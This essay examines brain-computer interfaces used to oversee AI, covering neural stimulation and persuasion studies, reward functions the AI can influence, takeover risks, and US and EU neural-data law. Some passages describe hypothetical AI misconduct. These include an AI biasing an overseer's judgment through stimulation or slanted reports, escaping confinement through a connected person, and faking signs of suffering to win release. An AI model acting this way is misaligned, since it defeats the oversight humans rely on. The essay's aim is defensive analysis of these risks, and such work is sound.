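Experiments have shown that a model can be used to create images that produce a specific brain response. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo recorded from visual neurons in monkeys looking at pictures. They used an artificial neural network to predict the neurons' responses, and then to create images that would activate chosen groups of neurons. These images raised activity above the levels that natural pictures produced. The control was imperfect, but the researchers could often raise activity at one recording site while keeping it low at neighboring sites.

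That team built its model first and tested the images afterwards. Also in 2019, Carlos Ponce and colleagues changed the images during the experiment, based on the neuron's responses. They showed a monkey a set of computer-generated images, measured how strongly a neuron fired at each one, and combined features of the best images to make the next set. Over many rounds, the images excited the neuron more and more. The method didn't require a theory of what the neuron responded to.

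Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) did something similar with people and sentences in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*. They used brain scans of responses to 1,000 sentences to build a GPT-based model that predicts how strongly the brain's language areas will respond to a sentence. They then used the model to select new sentences that would increase or suppress that response. The sentences had the intended effects in people whose scans had not been used to build the model.

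Changing a considered opinion would be much harder. Tuckute and colleagues reported that the strength of the response depended mainly on how surprising and well formed a sentence was, so a strange sentence may produce a strong response without convincing anyone. To steer an overseer, an AI would need a measurable signal of belief in a particular claim, such as "this code handles refunds," and no one has found a reliable one. The overseer's opinion also depends on memories, tests and later reflection, but these experiments measured only responses to single items.

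The image generator that Zhang and colleagues linked to viewers' EEG came closer to using approval as a target. It worked by improving the picture to suit the viewer, not by changing what the viewer wanted. But if the target is a signal of satisfaction, a feedback loop can reach it either by improving the output or by changing what the person wants.

Software can already choose persuasive replies without brain data. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, it picked the reply with the largest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-source models, but only about 0.6 points for commercial models.

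Brain recordings might improve such predictions. If the candidates' true effects follow a normal curve, the expected gain from picking the best of 12 predictions is roughly:

gain per reply = 1.63 × *r* × *σ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the candidates' persuasiveness, and *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual effect. If *σ* is 1 point and *r* is 0.2, each choice gains about a third of a point. If brain data raised *r* to 0.4, the gain would double. These values are invented, and nobody has measured how much brain data would improve the predictions.

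Studies of personalization give some reason to doubt that the improvement would be large. In the 2025 study, giving the models information about a participant's attitudes and background increased their effect by only 0.43 points on average. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a study by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. Unlike a profile, brain data could also show how someone was reacting to the current sentence.

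### Stimulation that changes judgment, intention or mood

An AI with write access to the overseer's brain could change a judgment without sending any message for the overseer to evaluate. The clearest evidence comes from *Cortical microstimulation influences judgements of motion direction* (1990), in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome trained monkeys to report which way a cloud of dots was moving. Some dots moved together while the others moved at random, so the direction could be hard to see.

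Neurons in the part of the visual cortex that handles motion each respond most strongly to a particular direction, and those that respond to similar directions sit close together. The researchers passed a weak electric current through one such cluster while the monkeys watched the dots. The monkeys reported that cluster's direction more often. The current seems to have acted like extra evidence, much as if a few more dots had moved that way.

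A similar push toward approval would move an overseer's threshold for rejecting work without changing *d′*, her ability to tell good work from bad. If stimulation made everything look better by half a standard deviation, an overseer who used to catch 80% of errors and wrongly reject 20% of good work would catch 63% and wrongly reject 9%.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty:

| | Without the push | With the push |
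|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs approved | 10 | 18 |
| Good outputs rejected | 190 | 85 |
| Share of verdicts that are correct | 80% | 90% |

Her accuracy would improve because most outputs are good, while the number of faults she let through would almost double.

No one has shown that stimulation can push a judgment about computer code in this way. Judgments about motion are unusually easy to target because the brain groups neurons by the direction of motion they respond to, and researchers know where those groups are. They know of no similar group of neurons that signals that code is safe.

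Stimulation can also produce a feeling of intention. *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget et al., 2009) studied seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. Stimulating parts of the parietal cortex, toward the back of the brain, made patients want to move a hand, arm or foot, or to speak. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although the researchers detected no muscle activity. Stimulating a region farther forward made patients move, but they firmly denied that they had moved.

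An overseer in the same state might believe she had pressed "reject" when her hand had not moved. A screen showing which command the computer received would reveal the mistake. The screen would be less useful if stimulation made her want to press "approve," because the command would match her intention. But Desmurget's patients felt a general urge to move and did not form a reason for choosing one option over another. An overseer who has to explain her verdict would need such a reason.

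Doctors have much more experience with deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver current to deep brain structures, usually to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI in neural interfaces, notes that continuous stimulation can relieve symptoms but also affect mood and thinking. In a case Bejjani and colleagues reported in 1999, a 65-year-old woman with no psychiatric history became profoundly sad within seconds of stimulation at one site. Her sadness lifted less than 90 seconds after doctors turned the current off.

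Deep brain stimulation (DBS) has well-established short-term effects on mood, but researchers dispute whether it causes lasting changes in personality. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that many discussed such changes but few offered first-hand evidence. Patients' personalities may also appear to change because their illness progresses, their medication changes or they can suddenly do more.

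Newer systems monitor brain activity linked to symptoms and automatically adjust the stimulation in response, so they are closed loops with write access. According to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, a learning controller could drift from the behavior doctors approved, and neither patient nor doctor could inspect why it made a particular decision. The essay also says that no practical obstacle prevents a system that stabilizes a patient's mood from "nudging" it.

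An AI may be able to control an overseer's mood through the interface, but controlling a specific opinion would be harder. A device that made an overseer more cheerful might make her less cautious about everything, but it couldn't make her approve a piece of faulty billing code while she still rejected other bad code. An AI whose only goal was to get more of its work approved might not need that precision.

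### Whether the overseer would notice

People can defend choices they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of face photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, a failure the researchers call choice blindness. Many gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected.

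Moral opinions are vulnerable too. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed the meaning of two statements that people had just rated on a survey. When participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of their original position.

The overseer's explanation is therefore weak evidence that a verdict was her own. If stimulation or a biased AI had moved her toward approving the billing code, she might sincerely explain that it was tidy and had passed its tests. However, these experiments changed the record of a choice, not the process of choosing, and few participants had studied the question beforehand. A programmer who had seen a refund fail would be much more likely to object if her verdict were recorded as an approval.

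Written reasons would be more useful if she recorded them before the AI or the device could influence her. Before seeing any of the code, she could list the tests it must pass. She could then compare her verdict with the list. This would expose some changes in her standards, though not those that occurred before she wrote the list.

An organization could also test her on outputs with known faults, with the device on and off. In the earlier example, the push toward approval raised the share of missed faults from 20% to 37%. A difference of that size would be clearly distinguishable from chance with 200 faulty outputs in each condition, but borderline with 50. The test fails if the AI can recognize the trial outputs and stop pushing her toward approval while she reviews them. It also works only for questions that have a correct answer, and many questions about values don't.

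### When the AI can change the standard that scores it

Developers often judge an AI by how satisfied people are with it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what goes wrong when the AI can change what satisfies people. Its mathematical model includes the person's "cognitive state," meaning the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person scores the AI's actions. The AI's actions can change this state as well as the outside world.

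If the person scores each action when it happens, the AI's total score is:

total = *R*(*a*₁; *θ*₁) + *R*(*a*₂; *θ*₂) + … + *R*(*aₙ*; *θₙ*)

Here *aₜ* is the action at step *t*, *θₜ* is the person's cognitive state at that step, and *R* is the score a person in that state gives the action. The AI can raise the total score by choosing actions the person already likes, or by changing *θ* so that the person likes other actions.

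In one example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later showing at +100. The total is positive from the third showing on, so an AI that maximizes the total over a long enough period will convert him.

The same problem can arise in code review. Suppose an agent can write either a plain report, which lists everything it has not tested, or a slanted report, which stresses what works. At first the programmer scores plain reports at 6 out of 10 and slanted ones at 2. Reading one slanted report changes her expectations. She then scores slanted reports at 9 and plain ones, which she now finds needlessly gloomy, at 3. The table compares four reports of each kind.

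| Standards that score the reports | Four plain reports | Four slanted reports |
|---|---|---|
| Those she holds at the time | 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24 | 2 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 29 |
| Her original standards | 24 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 |
| Those she holds at the end | 24 | 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 36 |

The slanted reports do better on the scores she actually gives, and her average approval rises from 6 to 7.25. But she now hears less about what the agent has not tested, so she is probably missing more faults. High approval no longer shows that the agent behaved well, because its behavior helped produce the approval.

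Scoring everything by her original standards would fix this case, but it would also stop the agent from teaching her to value anything new. Suppose the second kind of report explained unfamiliar security checks instead. She might find it tedious at first and score it 2, then learn why the checks matter, score it 9 and consider the plain report inadequate. The table would be identical, but this influence would be good for her. Carroll and colleagues point out that we can't always tell from the numbers alone whether a change in someone's preferences is legitimate.

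They compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. For example, an AI that considered only its next score would write the plain report, because it scores 6 rather than 2. But this rule can also reward clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later. Another rule allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as that of doing nothing. This protects Bob, but if the plain report were the default, it would also forbid the report on security checks.

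Doctors have faced a similar choice. In 2004, Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose deep brain stimulation restored his movement but made him manic. Without it he was mentally competent but bedridden. The doctors relied on the judgment he made with the stimulation off, and he chose to have it turned back on and live in a psychiatric hospital. An organization could likewise have an overseer confirm important decisions with the device switched off, though this would not undo anything she had learned while it was on.

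Thorough tests of a random sample would again show whether faults were going undetected, whatever scores she gave. For questions of value, a company could compare her judgments with those of people who have never worked with the agent. Disagreement would be a reason to investigate, though it wouldn't prove that the agent had misled her, since she might have learned more than they have.

### Whether write access would make takeover easier

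The most serious objection to using brain interfaces in oversight is that a hostile AI could take control of the overseer through one. niplav starts from the common idea that developers could confine a dangerous AI to computers with little access to the outside world. If the AI could control the actions of a person connected to it by a write interface, it could escape by using that person to start copies of itself on other machines or gain access to factories.

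Limiting the connection to a few bits and a small brain region might not be enough to protect the overseer's judgment. niplav argues that brain regions aren't isolated from one another, and that humans have had long practice at resisting manipulation through speech but none at resisting hostile signals sent directly to their neurons.

Write access to an overseer's brain would plausibly increase the risk that an AI could change her judgment, but it is unclear by how much. Brain stimulation has biased simple judgments, produced urges to move and altered mood. No experiment has made a person carry out a plan, and an AI would have to learn how to do that in a particular brain without anyone noticing the failed attempts. It might be easier for the AI to persuade the overseer or deceive her about what her actions would do, and it could do either without write access.

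However, a more useful device would also be riskier. A write interface could greatly speed up oversight only if it could deliver something like an understanding of the billing code, and a device that could do that could also deliver a false understanding. Today's devices are much less dangerous partly because they can't deliver that kind of understanding.

*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) describes a related limit. Its model assumes that a decision is authentically the user's only if the user's own brain does the processing that settles it. Under that assumption, a more powerful device can't help the user make more authentic decisions than their brain can handle, because the brain still has to take in what the device sends. The model isn't based on data. But if this assumption is right, an overseer who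 used a powerful device to approve ten times as much work would be leaving much of the judging to the device.

niplav accepts that a read-only interface would avoid direct takeover, because it can't change brain activity. It would still let an AI learn about human psychology faster, and the AI could use what it learned in its words and pictures. niplav also describes a manipulation that needs no brain access. An AI that knew how researchers inspect its internal workings might alter them to mislead the researchers, for example by showing signs that it was suffering from its confinement. An overseer might then sympathize with the AI and want to release it.

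Making the interface read-only therefore answers the takeover argument, but it protects the overseer's judgment more generally only if the AI under review does not receive her brain signals. Without them, the AI could still persuade her, but it would have to learn what worked from her replies and actions, as it does when she uses a screen. This condition would rule out an agent that used her brain signals to adjust its explanations when she became confused, unless a separate system handled the signals and passed on only a request to explain something again.

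These protections also depend on the security of the device. Many implants use wireless connections and receive software updates, and an intruder might use either to steal brain data or change the stimulation. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* recommends decoding signals on the implant or a nearby unit, so that only finished commands leave it. For devices that stimulate, it recommends limits on electrical current that software cannot exceed without clinical review, and records that let doctors restore an earlier version.

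The people who maintain an overseer's brain interface should prevent the AI under review from writing or installing the interface's software. Even with that precaution, a device whose stimulating electrodes are switched off in software stops being read-only if that software is altered. A software update cannot enable stimulation if the hardware has no way to deliver current to the brain.

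## What the law protects: brain data, manipulation and human oversight

No legislature has written rules specifically for people who oversee AI through a brain implant. The laws most likely to apply deal separately with personal data, employment, manipulative AI and human oversight, and they are not always compatible.

Suppose an AI company in California employs a reviewer to check its models. One model ranks job applicants, and she approves or rejects each shortlist through an implant that can record and stimulate her brain activity. The company wants to keep the recordings, both to improve the decoder and to show regulators that she really checked the shortlists. Whether it may do so depends on the laws about recording and keeping brain data. Other laws determine who may alter her judgment and who must prove that her review was real.

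### What the recordings could reveal

In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford reported in the journal *Cell* that speech implants can pick up inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. They studied four people with severe paralysis who had electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Imagining words produced brain activity similar to trying to say them, though generally weaker. When participants imagined sentences on cue, a decoder with a 125,000-word vocabulary got 26% to 54% of the words wrong. That error rate is far higher than Harrell's for attempted speech, but low enough to convey some sentences.

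Kunz and colleagues also tested whether a decoder would pick up words that people had not meant to communicate. In one task, participants memorized a sequence of arrows, and in another, they counted colored shapes on a screen. Nobody told them to speak silently, but the decoder found traces of the directions and numbers they were apparently repeating to themselves. When participants thought about open-ended topics, its output was mostly nonsense.

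An employer therefore couldn't use this method today to read what the reviewer privately thinks of her manager. But people often read, rehearse sentences and count silently while they work, and recordings of a review might contain some of those words.

*Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes limiting commercial decoders to brain areas that control movement unless the patient agrees to more. The essay's rationale is that these areas carry attempts to produce output, while private thoughts arise elsewhere. The Stanford results weaken that argument, because the inner speech was in the motor cortex. The limit might still protect memories and preferences.

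Kunz and colleagues tested two better-targeted protections. The first trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, so it responded only when a person attempted to speak. The second, for people who prefer inner speech because it is less tiring, kept the decoder locked until the user imagined the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang." The system recognized the phrase more than 98% of the time. The test was too short to show how often the decoder would unlock by accident over months of work, though an unusual phrase should make that rare.

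Both protections limit what the decoder outputs, but the implant still records the underlying brain activity. A company that kept the raw recordings could run a different decoder on them years later, so storage rules matter as much as the design of the device.

### State privacy laws in the United States

In 2024, Colorado passed the first US state privacy law to name neural data. The findings in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) declare that collecting neural data always involves involuntary disclosure, because people can't choose which neural information to reveal. The binding definition is much narrower because it places neural data within "biological data," which covers only data that someone uses, or intends to use, for identification.

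Victory (2025), in *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem*, doubts that this definition covers much, because companies do not currently use neural data to identify people. It would probably apply if the reviewer's company used her signals to check that she, and not a colleague, had approved a shortlist, but probably not if the company decoded them only to learn her verdict.

California's definition, also from 2024, does not require identification. It covers information from measuring the brain, the spinal cord or the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body. But Victory points out that neural data gets the law's extra protection only when a business uses it to infer characteristics about someone. Estimating the reviewer's tendency to lose concentration would probably qualify, but decoding "reject" might not.

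Later laws draw the boundaries differently. The table combines Victory's comparison with the law firm Cooley's analysis of Vermont's law, *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026).

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Nervous system covered | Important limit or duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB 24-1058 | In force since August 2024 | Central and peripheral | Covers only data used or intended for identification |
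| California SB 1223 | In force since January 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excludes data inferred from nonneural information |
| Montana SB 163 | In force since October 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation; may reach only companies that handle genetic data |
| Connecticut SB 1295 | In force since July 2026 | Central only | Does not expressly exclude inferred data |
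| Vermont S.71 | Takes effect in January 2028 | Central only | Requires consent and a use reasonably necessary for the original purpose |

Delaware's governor signed a sixth law in September 2026. From January 2027, it adds neural data to the state's list of sensitive data, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Delaware joins the “fun,” amends state consumer privacy law* (2026).

The reviewer's biggest problem under most of these laws is that she is an employee. Colorado and Connecticut, for example, define "consumer" to exclude people acting in an employment role. California's general privacy law does cover employees of the businesses it regulates, so she could ask what data her company holds about her and, with exceptions, have it deleted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* notes that some of Delaware's new duties on profiling protect "residents"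 rather than "consumers." That wording might cover people at work.

Inferred data is another gap. The company could estimate the reviewer's stress from her brain activity, or from her pupils, breathing and heart rate. California and Montana treat the estimate from brain activity as neural data but not the estimate from the other signals, which Victory objects may be just as revealing. But a definition that covered every product of the nervous system would include typing and moving a mouse. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* reports that some state proposals expressly include information derived from behavior and others exclude it.

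States also attach different duties to the data. Montana often requires separate consent for each purpose and each third party, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). Vermont will let a company use neural data only as far as is reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it was collected, even with consent. Cooley considers it arguable that training AI on the data to improve the same product would pass this test, but the statute doesn't settle the point. Under a rule like this, the company would have a better case for improving the reviewer's decoder than for training its hiring model on her reactions.

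Members of Congress have introduced bills on neural data, but none had become law as of 2026, according to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026). The best-known is the MIND Act, which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to study neural data and recommend a framework for regulating it. The bill defines neural data as information obtained by measuring the central or peripheral nervous system with neurotechnology, but it also asks the FTC to consider related data such as eye movements and heart rate. It would not immediately give the reviewer any right over her recordings. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

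### What an employer may collect

Employers have reasons to want brain data even when they don't need it for oversight. Software can use it to predict when people will be most productive and when they should take a break, according to CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026).

California responded with AB 1883, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. It is one of several workplace laws announced in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The law sets no start date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

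The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect employees' neural data or to recognize, infer or predict their emotions. It has no exception for consent, so if the ban covers the reviewer's implant, her agreement would not make it lawful for the company to collect her neural data.

It is uncertain whether the law covers her implant. The law defines a workplace surveillance tool as any device that collects employees' data, communications or behavior by means other than direct observation by a person. An implant with an AI decoder fits that definition. The decoded verdict also seems to fit the definition of neural data, because the computer produces it by measuring her brain activity. On this reading, the company could not lawfully collect even the word "reject" through the implant, although it could collect the same verdict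 if she entered it with a mouse.

The company could reply that the reviewer uses the implant to communicate and that no one uses it to watch her. That argument would be stronger for someone like Harrell, who keeps a full-time job with the help of his own medical implant. A court would probably hesitate to interpret a worker-protection law so that it stopped him from messaging his colleagues. The argument would be weaker if the company chose the implant, stored its recordings and checked them for signs of fatigue.

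Two other provisions could matter to an AI company. The first says the section doesn't prohibit surveillance tools used "to ensure safety." A company might claim that reviewing AI is safety work, but lawmakers were probably thinking of workplace accidents. The wording also leaves it unclear whether this provision overrides the ban on neural data. The second exempts some defense, space and aviation work where a federal law or contract makes the tool reasonably necessary. A reviewer of military AI might have less protection than one who checks hiring software.

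The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, which is trivial for a large company if a year of recording counts as one violation. If each of 300 verdicts a day counted separately, the maximum would be $150,000 a day. Courts can also order an employer to stop the violations.

AB 1883 doesn't address whether an employer may require an implant. A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 2994, would, as introduced, prevent employers from making neurotechnology a condition of employment or pay, and from using neural data in employment decisions, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026). Such a rule would matter more for implants than for headbands, because an employee who resigns can't easily return an implant.

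UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It warns against using brain data to monitor productivity or build profiles of employees, and calls for explicit consent and transparency. The recommendation is not binding, so the reviewer could not sue under it. It also relies more on consent than AB 1883 does, which is a weakness at work, where an employee may agree because she fears losing her job.

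### European data protection and the Chilean ruling

If the company moved the reviewer's job to Dublin, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including an employee, so it would cover neural recordings that the company could link to her, even though it doesn't mention neural data.

The GDPR gives stronger protection to special categories of data, such as health data and biometric data used to identify someone. A recording that revealed epilepsy would clearly be health data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that reveals sensitive information indirectly can also belong to a special category, so how the data was measured matters less than in California. But no rule places all neural data in a special category, and a recording that the company used only to detect clicks might not qualify.

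European regulators generally doubt that employees can consent freely, because refusing an employer is difficult. The company would usually need another legal basis for recording the reviewer's brain activity, and it could keep only the data it needed for a stated purpose. The possibility of a future audit would be a poor justification for storing years of recordings.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Physical states such as fatigue do not count as emotions under the Act. A system that detected the reviewer's unease about a shortlist could therefore be illegal, while one that detected her fatigue might be allowed.

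Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Its Supreme Court applied that protection in August 2023 in a case against Emotiv, a US company that sells EEG headsets. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought a headset and found that he could not export his recordings without a paid license. Emotiv kept the data in its cloud and argued that he had accepted its terms and that it had the right to use anonymized data for research.

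The court ruled for Girardi, ordering Emotiv to delete his data and telling the health and customs authorities to examine the product. It also held that using such data for research required specific consent, even if the data was anonymized. The ruling still stands, but in Chile a judgment formally binds only the parties to the case. Girardi was a customer, so it is less clear how the court would treat an employee whose company claimed to need her data to prove it had supervised an AI.

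### Who may alter the reviewer's judgment

The data laws would do little to stop the company from stimulating the reviewer's brain to make her more willing to approve. The original version of Vermont's bill H.814 would have come closer by prohibiting devices from bypassing a person's conscious decisions without consent. Cooley reports that legislators removed this prohibition and the bill's other enforceable provisions before passing it in May 2026. The final version recognizes a right to protection from neurotechnological interventions but creates no duties for companies. It directs a state council to report by January 15, 2027 on whether more protection is needed.

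US law would give the reviewer some protection. Regulators control medical devices, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and she might be able to sue over an injury or unauthorized stimulation. But these rules were written for other problems, and she might have trouble showing that a slightly more cheerful mood was an injury.

The EU has a more specific rule. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, provided that several conditions are met:

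- The technique aims to distort a person's behavior materially, or has that effect.
- It does so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
- The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A recital, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the law, mentions machine-brain interfaces as a technology that could make such manipulation easier because they allow more control over the stimuli a person receives. According to the recital, no one needs to have intended the harm. This part of the Act has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

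Suppose the hiring model learned to trigger stimulation that lowered the reviewer's caution, and she approved a shortlist that unlawfully excluded older applicants. The applicants would be harmed rather than the reviewer, but Article 5 also covers harm to people other than the person manipulated. The hardest condition to prove would be that she would have rejected the shortlist without the stimulation. Her own account might not settle this, since people in the choice-blindness experiments defended choices they had never made. A large difference between her decisions with and without stimulation would be better evidence, though it would show a general effect and could not prove that stimulation changed this particular decision.

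The Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. So if an unreleased model manipulated the reviewer during testing into approving its release, the Article 5 ban might not apply, even though this is when a company would most need her judgment to be sound.

The ban also does not cover every influence that makes an overseer worse. A model that reported only the strengths of its shortlist might sway her without using a technique a regulator could prove deceptive. A single minor harm would also fall outside Article 5. But under the same recital, significant harm can accumulate over time, so thousands of minor harms might together qualify as significant.

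### Who must show that the review was real

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include most AI used to select job applicants. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

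The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind the reviewer's company.

When it does, the company will have to be able to show regulators that the hiring system complies. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, normally for at least six months. But Article 14 covers the system's design and sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A company could give the reviewer a clear display, a stop button and a lesson on automation bias, and still have no evidence that she noticed bad shortlists. The flight-simulator study of automation bias suggested that awareness alone offers limited protection, because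 training did not reduce errors of omission.

The Act is stricter about AI systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. The user generally may not act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it, and the log must identify those people. The Act does not require this for hiring systems, and many of the models that an AI company reviews, such as coding assistants, may not count as high-risk.

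Data protection law gives companies another reason to prove that a human review was real. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. European regulators have advised that the restriction still applies when a person merely approves the machine's output. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score could itself be such a decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. A company whose reviewer approved every shortlist within two seconds would struggle to show that a human had made the decision.

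California now has a narrower rule of this kind. On the day he signed AB 1883, the governor signed another law that prohibits employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss workers. A human must therefore make the decision, but AB 1883 restricts a type of data that an employer might want to use as evidence that this person was paying attention.

### When proof depends on private records

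The severity of this conflict depends on what the company needs to prove. The table lists records that an auditor might request and shows how California's definition of neural data would probably apply to them. No court has yet decided these questions.

| Record | What it could help to show | Neural data? |
|---|---|---|
| Files the reviewer opened and tests she ran | Whether she obtained relevant evidence | No |
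| Her catch rate on shortlists with known faults | Whether she can detect those faults | No |
| A verdict entered with a key | What she decided | No |
| A verdict decoded from her brain | What the decoder thought she decided | Probably |
| Times and strengths of stimulation | Whether the device could have altered her judgment | Probably not, unless they depend on her brain's responses |
| Raw brain recordings | Whether the decoder misread her; perhaps whether she was alert | Yes |

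Most of the useful evidence does not require brain recordings. The best way for an auditor to test whether the reviewer catches unfair shortlists is to give her some and count how many she catches. The auditor can run the test with stimulation on and off to check whether the stimulation influences her decisions. The test records can still be intrusive, and the GDPR would cover them as personal data, but they reveal far less than recordings of her inner speech could.

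Raw recordings also give a company only limited evidence that a human review was real. They might show that the reviewer was asleep, which would be strong evidence against a real review, but researchers know of no brain signal that shows a judgment was independent. Signs of close attention would not be enough, because a misleading report can persuade an attentive reviewer.

Brain recordings are hardest to replace when the reviewer claims that the decoder misread her. If she attempted "reject" and the company's log contains "approve," an investigator would want to run the original recording through the decoder again. The company could delete each recording once she confirmed the verdict on a screen. It could also avoid the dispute by having her enter verdicts by pressing a key.

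Laws about neural data should pay more attention to stimulation logs, which record when a device delivered current. An ordinary log describes only what the device did, so keeping it should raise fewer privacy problems than keeping brain recordings. But a closed-loop device sets each stimulus according to the brain's response, so someone who knew its rules could work backward from the log to infer something about the user's mental state. An auditor's access to that log would therefore need to be restricted, even though it contained no direct recording of the brain.

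Privacy law can also cause evidence to be lost after the event. Illinois HB 5179, another 2026 bill that Cooley describes, would require a covered company to delete a person's neural data within 30 days after the person withdraws consent. If such a rule covered the reviewer, she could resign and withdraw consent, and the company would have to delete the neural recordings from her past approvals. The GDPR also gives people a right to erasure but makes exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. A similar exception could preserve evidence for a real dispute, though a vague one would let companies keep everything.

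*Superintelligence, Superintimate* suggests having an independent trustee hold patients' recordings, with limits on how anyone may use them. The essay is mainly about medical research, but the same arrangement could help here. A trustee could hold the reviewer's recordings in encrypted form and release a few minutes of them only when she disputed a verdict or a court ordered it. The company would never see the rest. An employer that uses an implant to collect neural data for a trustee might still break AB 1883, but legislators could explicitly allow such an arrangement.

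### A duty of loyalty to the user

Rules about particular uses of data will miss some abuses, since nobody can list every abuse in advance. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose that AI systems that interpret brain data, and the companies that run them, should owe their users fiduciary duties. A fiduciary is someone whom the law requires to act in another person's interest, as a lawyer must act for a client. The law usually imposes this duty when one side has power that the other cannot easily check. People with brain interfaces cannot easily check the software's power over them because they can't see how it interprets their signals.

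The proposal includes a duty of loyalty, which would forbid a company to put profit or other people's interests ahead of the user's. Its duty of care would require thorough testing and monitoring, and respect for the user's own choices. Its duty of confidentiality would allow the company to share neural data only for the user's benefit and with explicit consent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer a model law that would apply these duties to any business that collects or processes neural data. The law would also require the business to be able to explain important decisions that its AI makes from the data.

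They would also build the duties into the software. One model would decode the brain signals and propose an action. A second, which they call a guardian model, would check that action against the fiduciary rules and could block it. For example, if an advertiser asked for the user's EEG, the guardian model should block the request.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also discuss brain activity that comes before a person is aware of intending to move. Their guardian would never let the system act on this activity alone, but it could make the interface more sensitive to the movement the person seemed about to attempt. That is sensible for a robotic arm, but for verdicts it would raise the odds of the expected answer before the reviewer had made up her mind, just as a language model can. If she hesitated and then changed from "approve" to "reject," the system would have made her final choice harder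 to detect.

The proposal has other difficulties, several of which its authors acknowledge. The guardian's developers might specify the user's interests badly, so that it could follow its rules and still harm her. It might also face a situation its training did not cover, such as a police demand for recordings. Human feedback can teach an AI to appear loyal during tests without making it loyal in use. If the same company built the hiring model and the guardian, the two might share blind spots.

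A guardian could also be too protective. If the reviewer wanted to share a recording with a researcher, the guardian might refuse because it judged the recipient untrustworthy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that it should usually warn her or offer a safer option, and pause to explain if she seemed confused or under pressure. This would preserve more of her freedom, but the AI would have to judge from her brain activity whether her decision was sound, which gives a lot of power to a device meant to protect her independence.

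Companies might resist a duty that cost them money. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend outside review boards, changes to corporate charters and separate bodies to hold the data. They also argue that fiduciary duties would be more flexible than a ban, since a crude EEG recording may reveal little. This is a fair criticism of broad laws, but AB 1883 is much easier to apply than a fiduciary duty. An employee can often find out whether her employer collects neural data, but it would be much harder for her to prove that software had worked against her interests.

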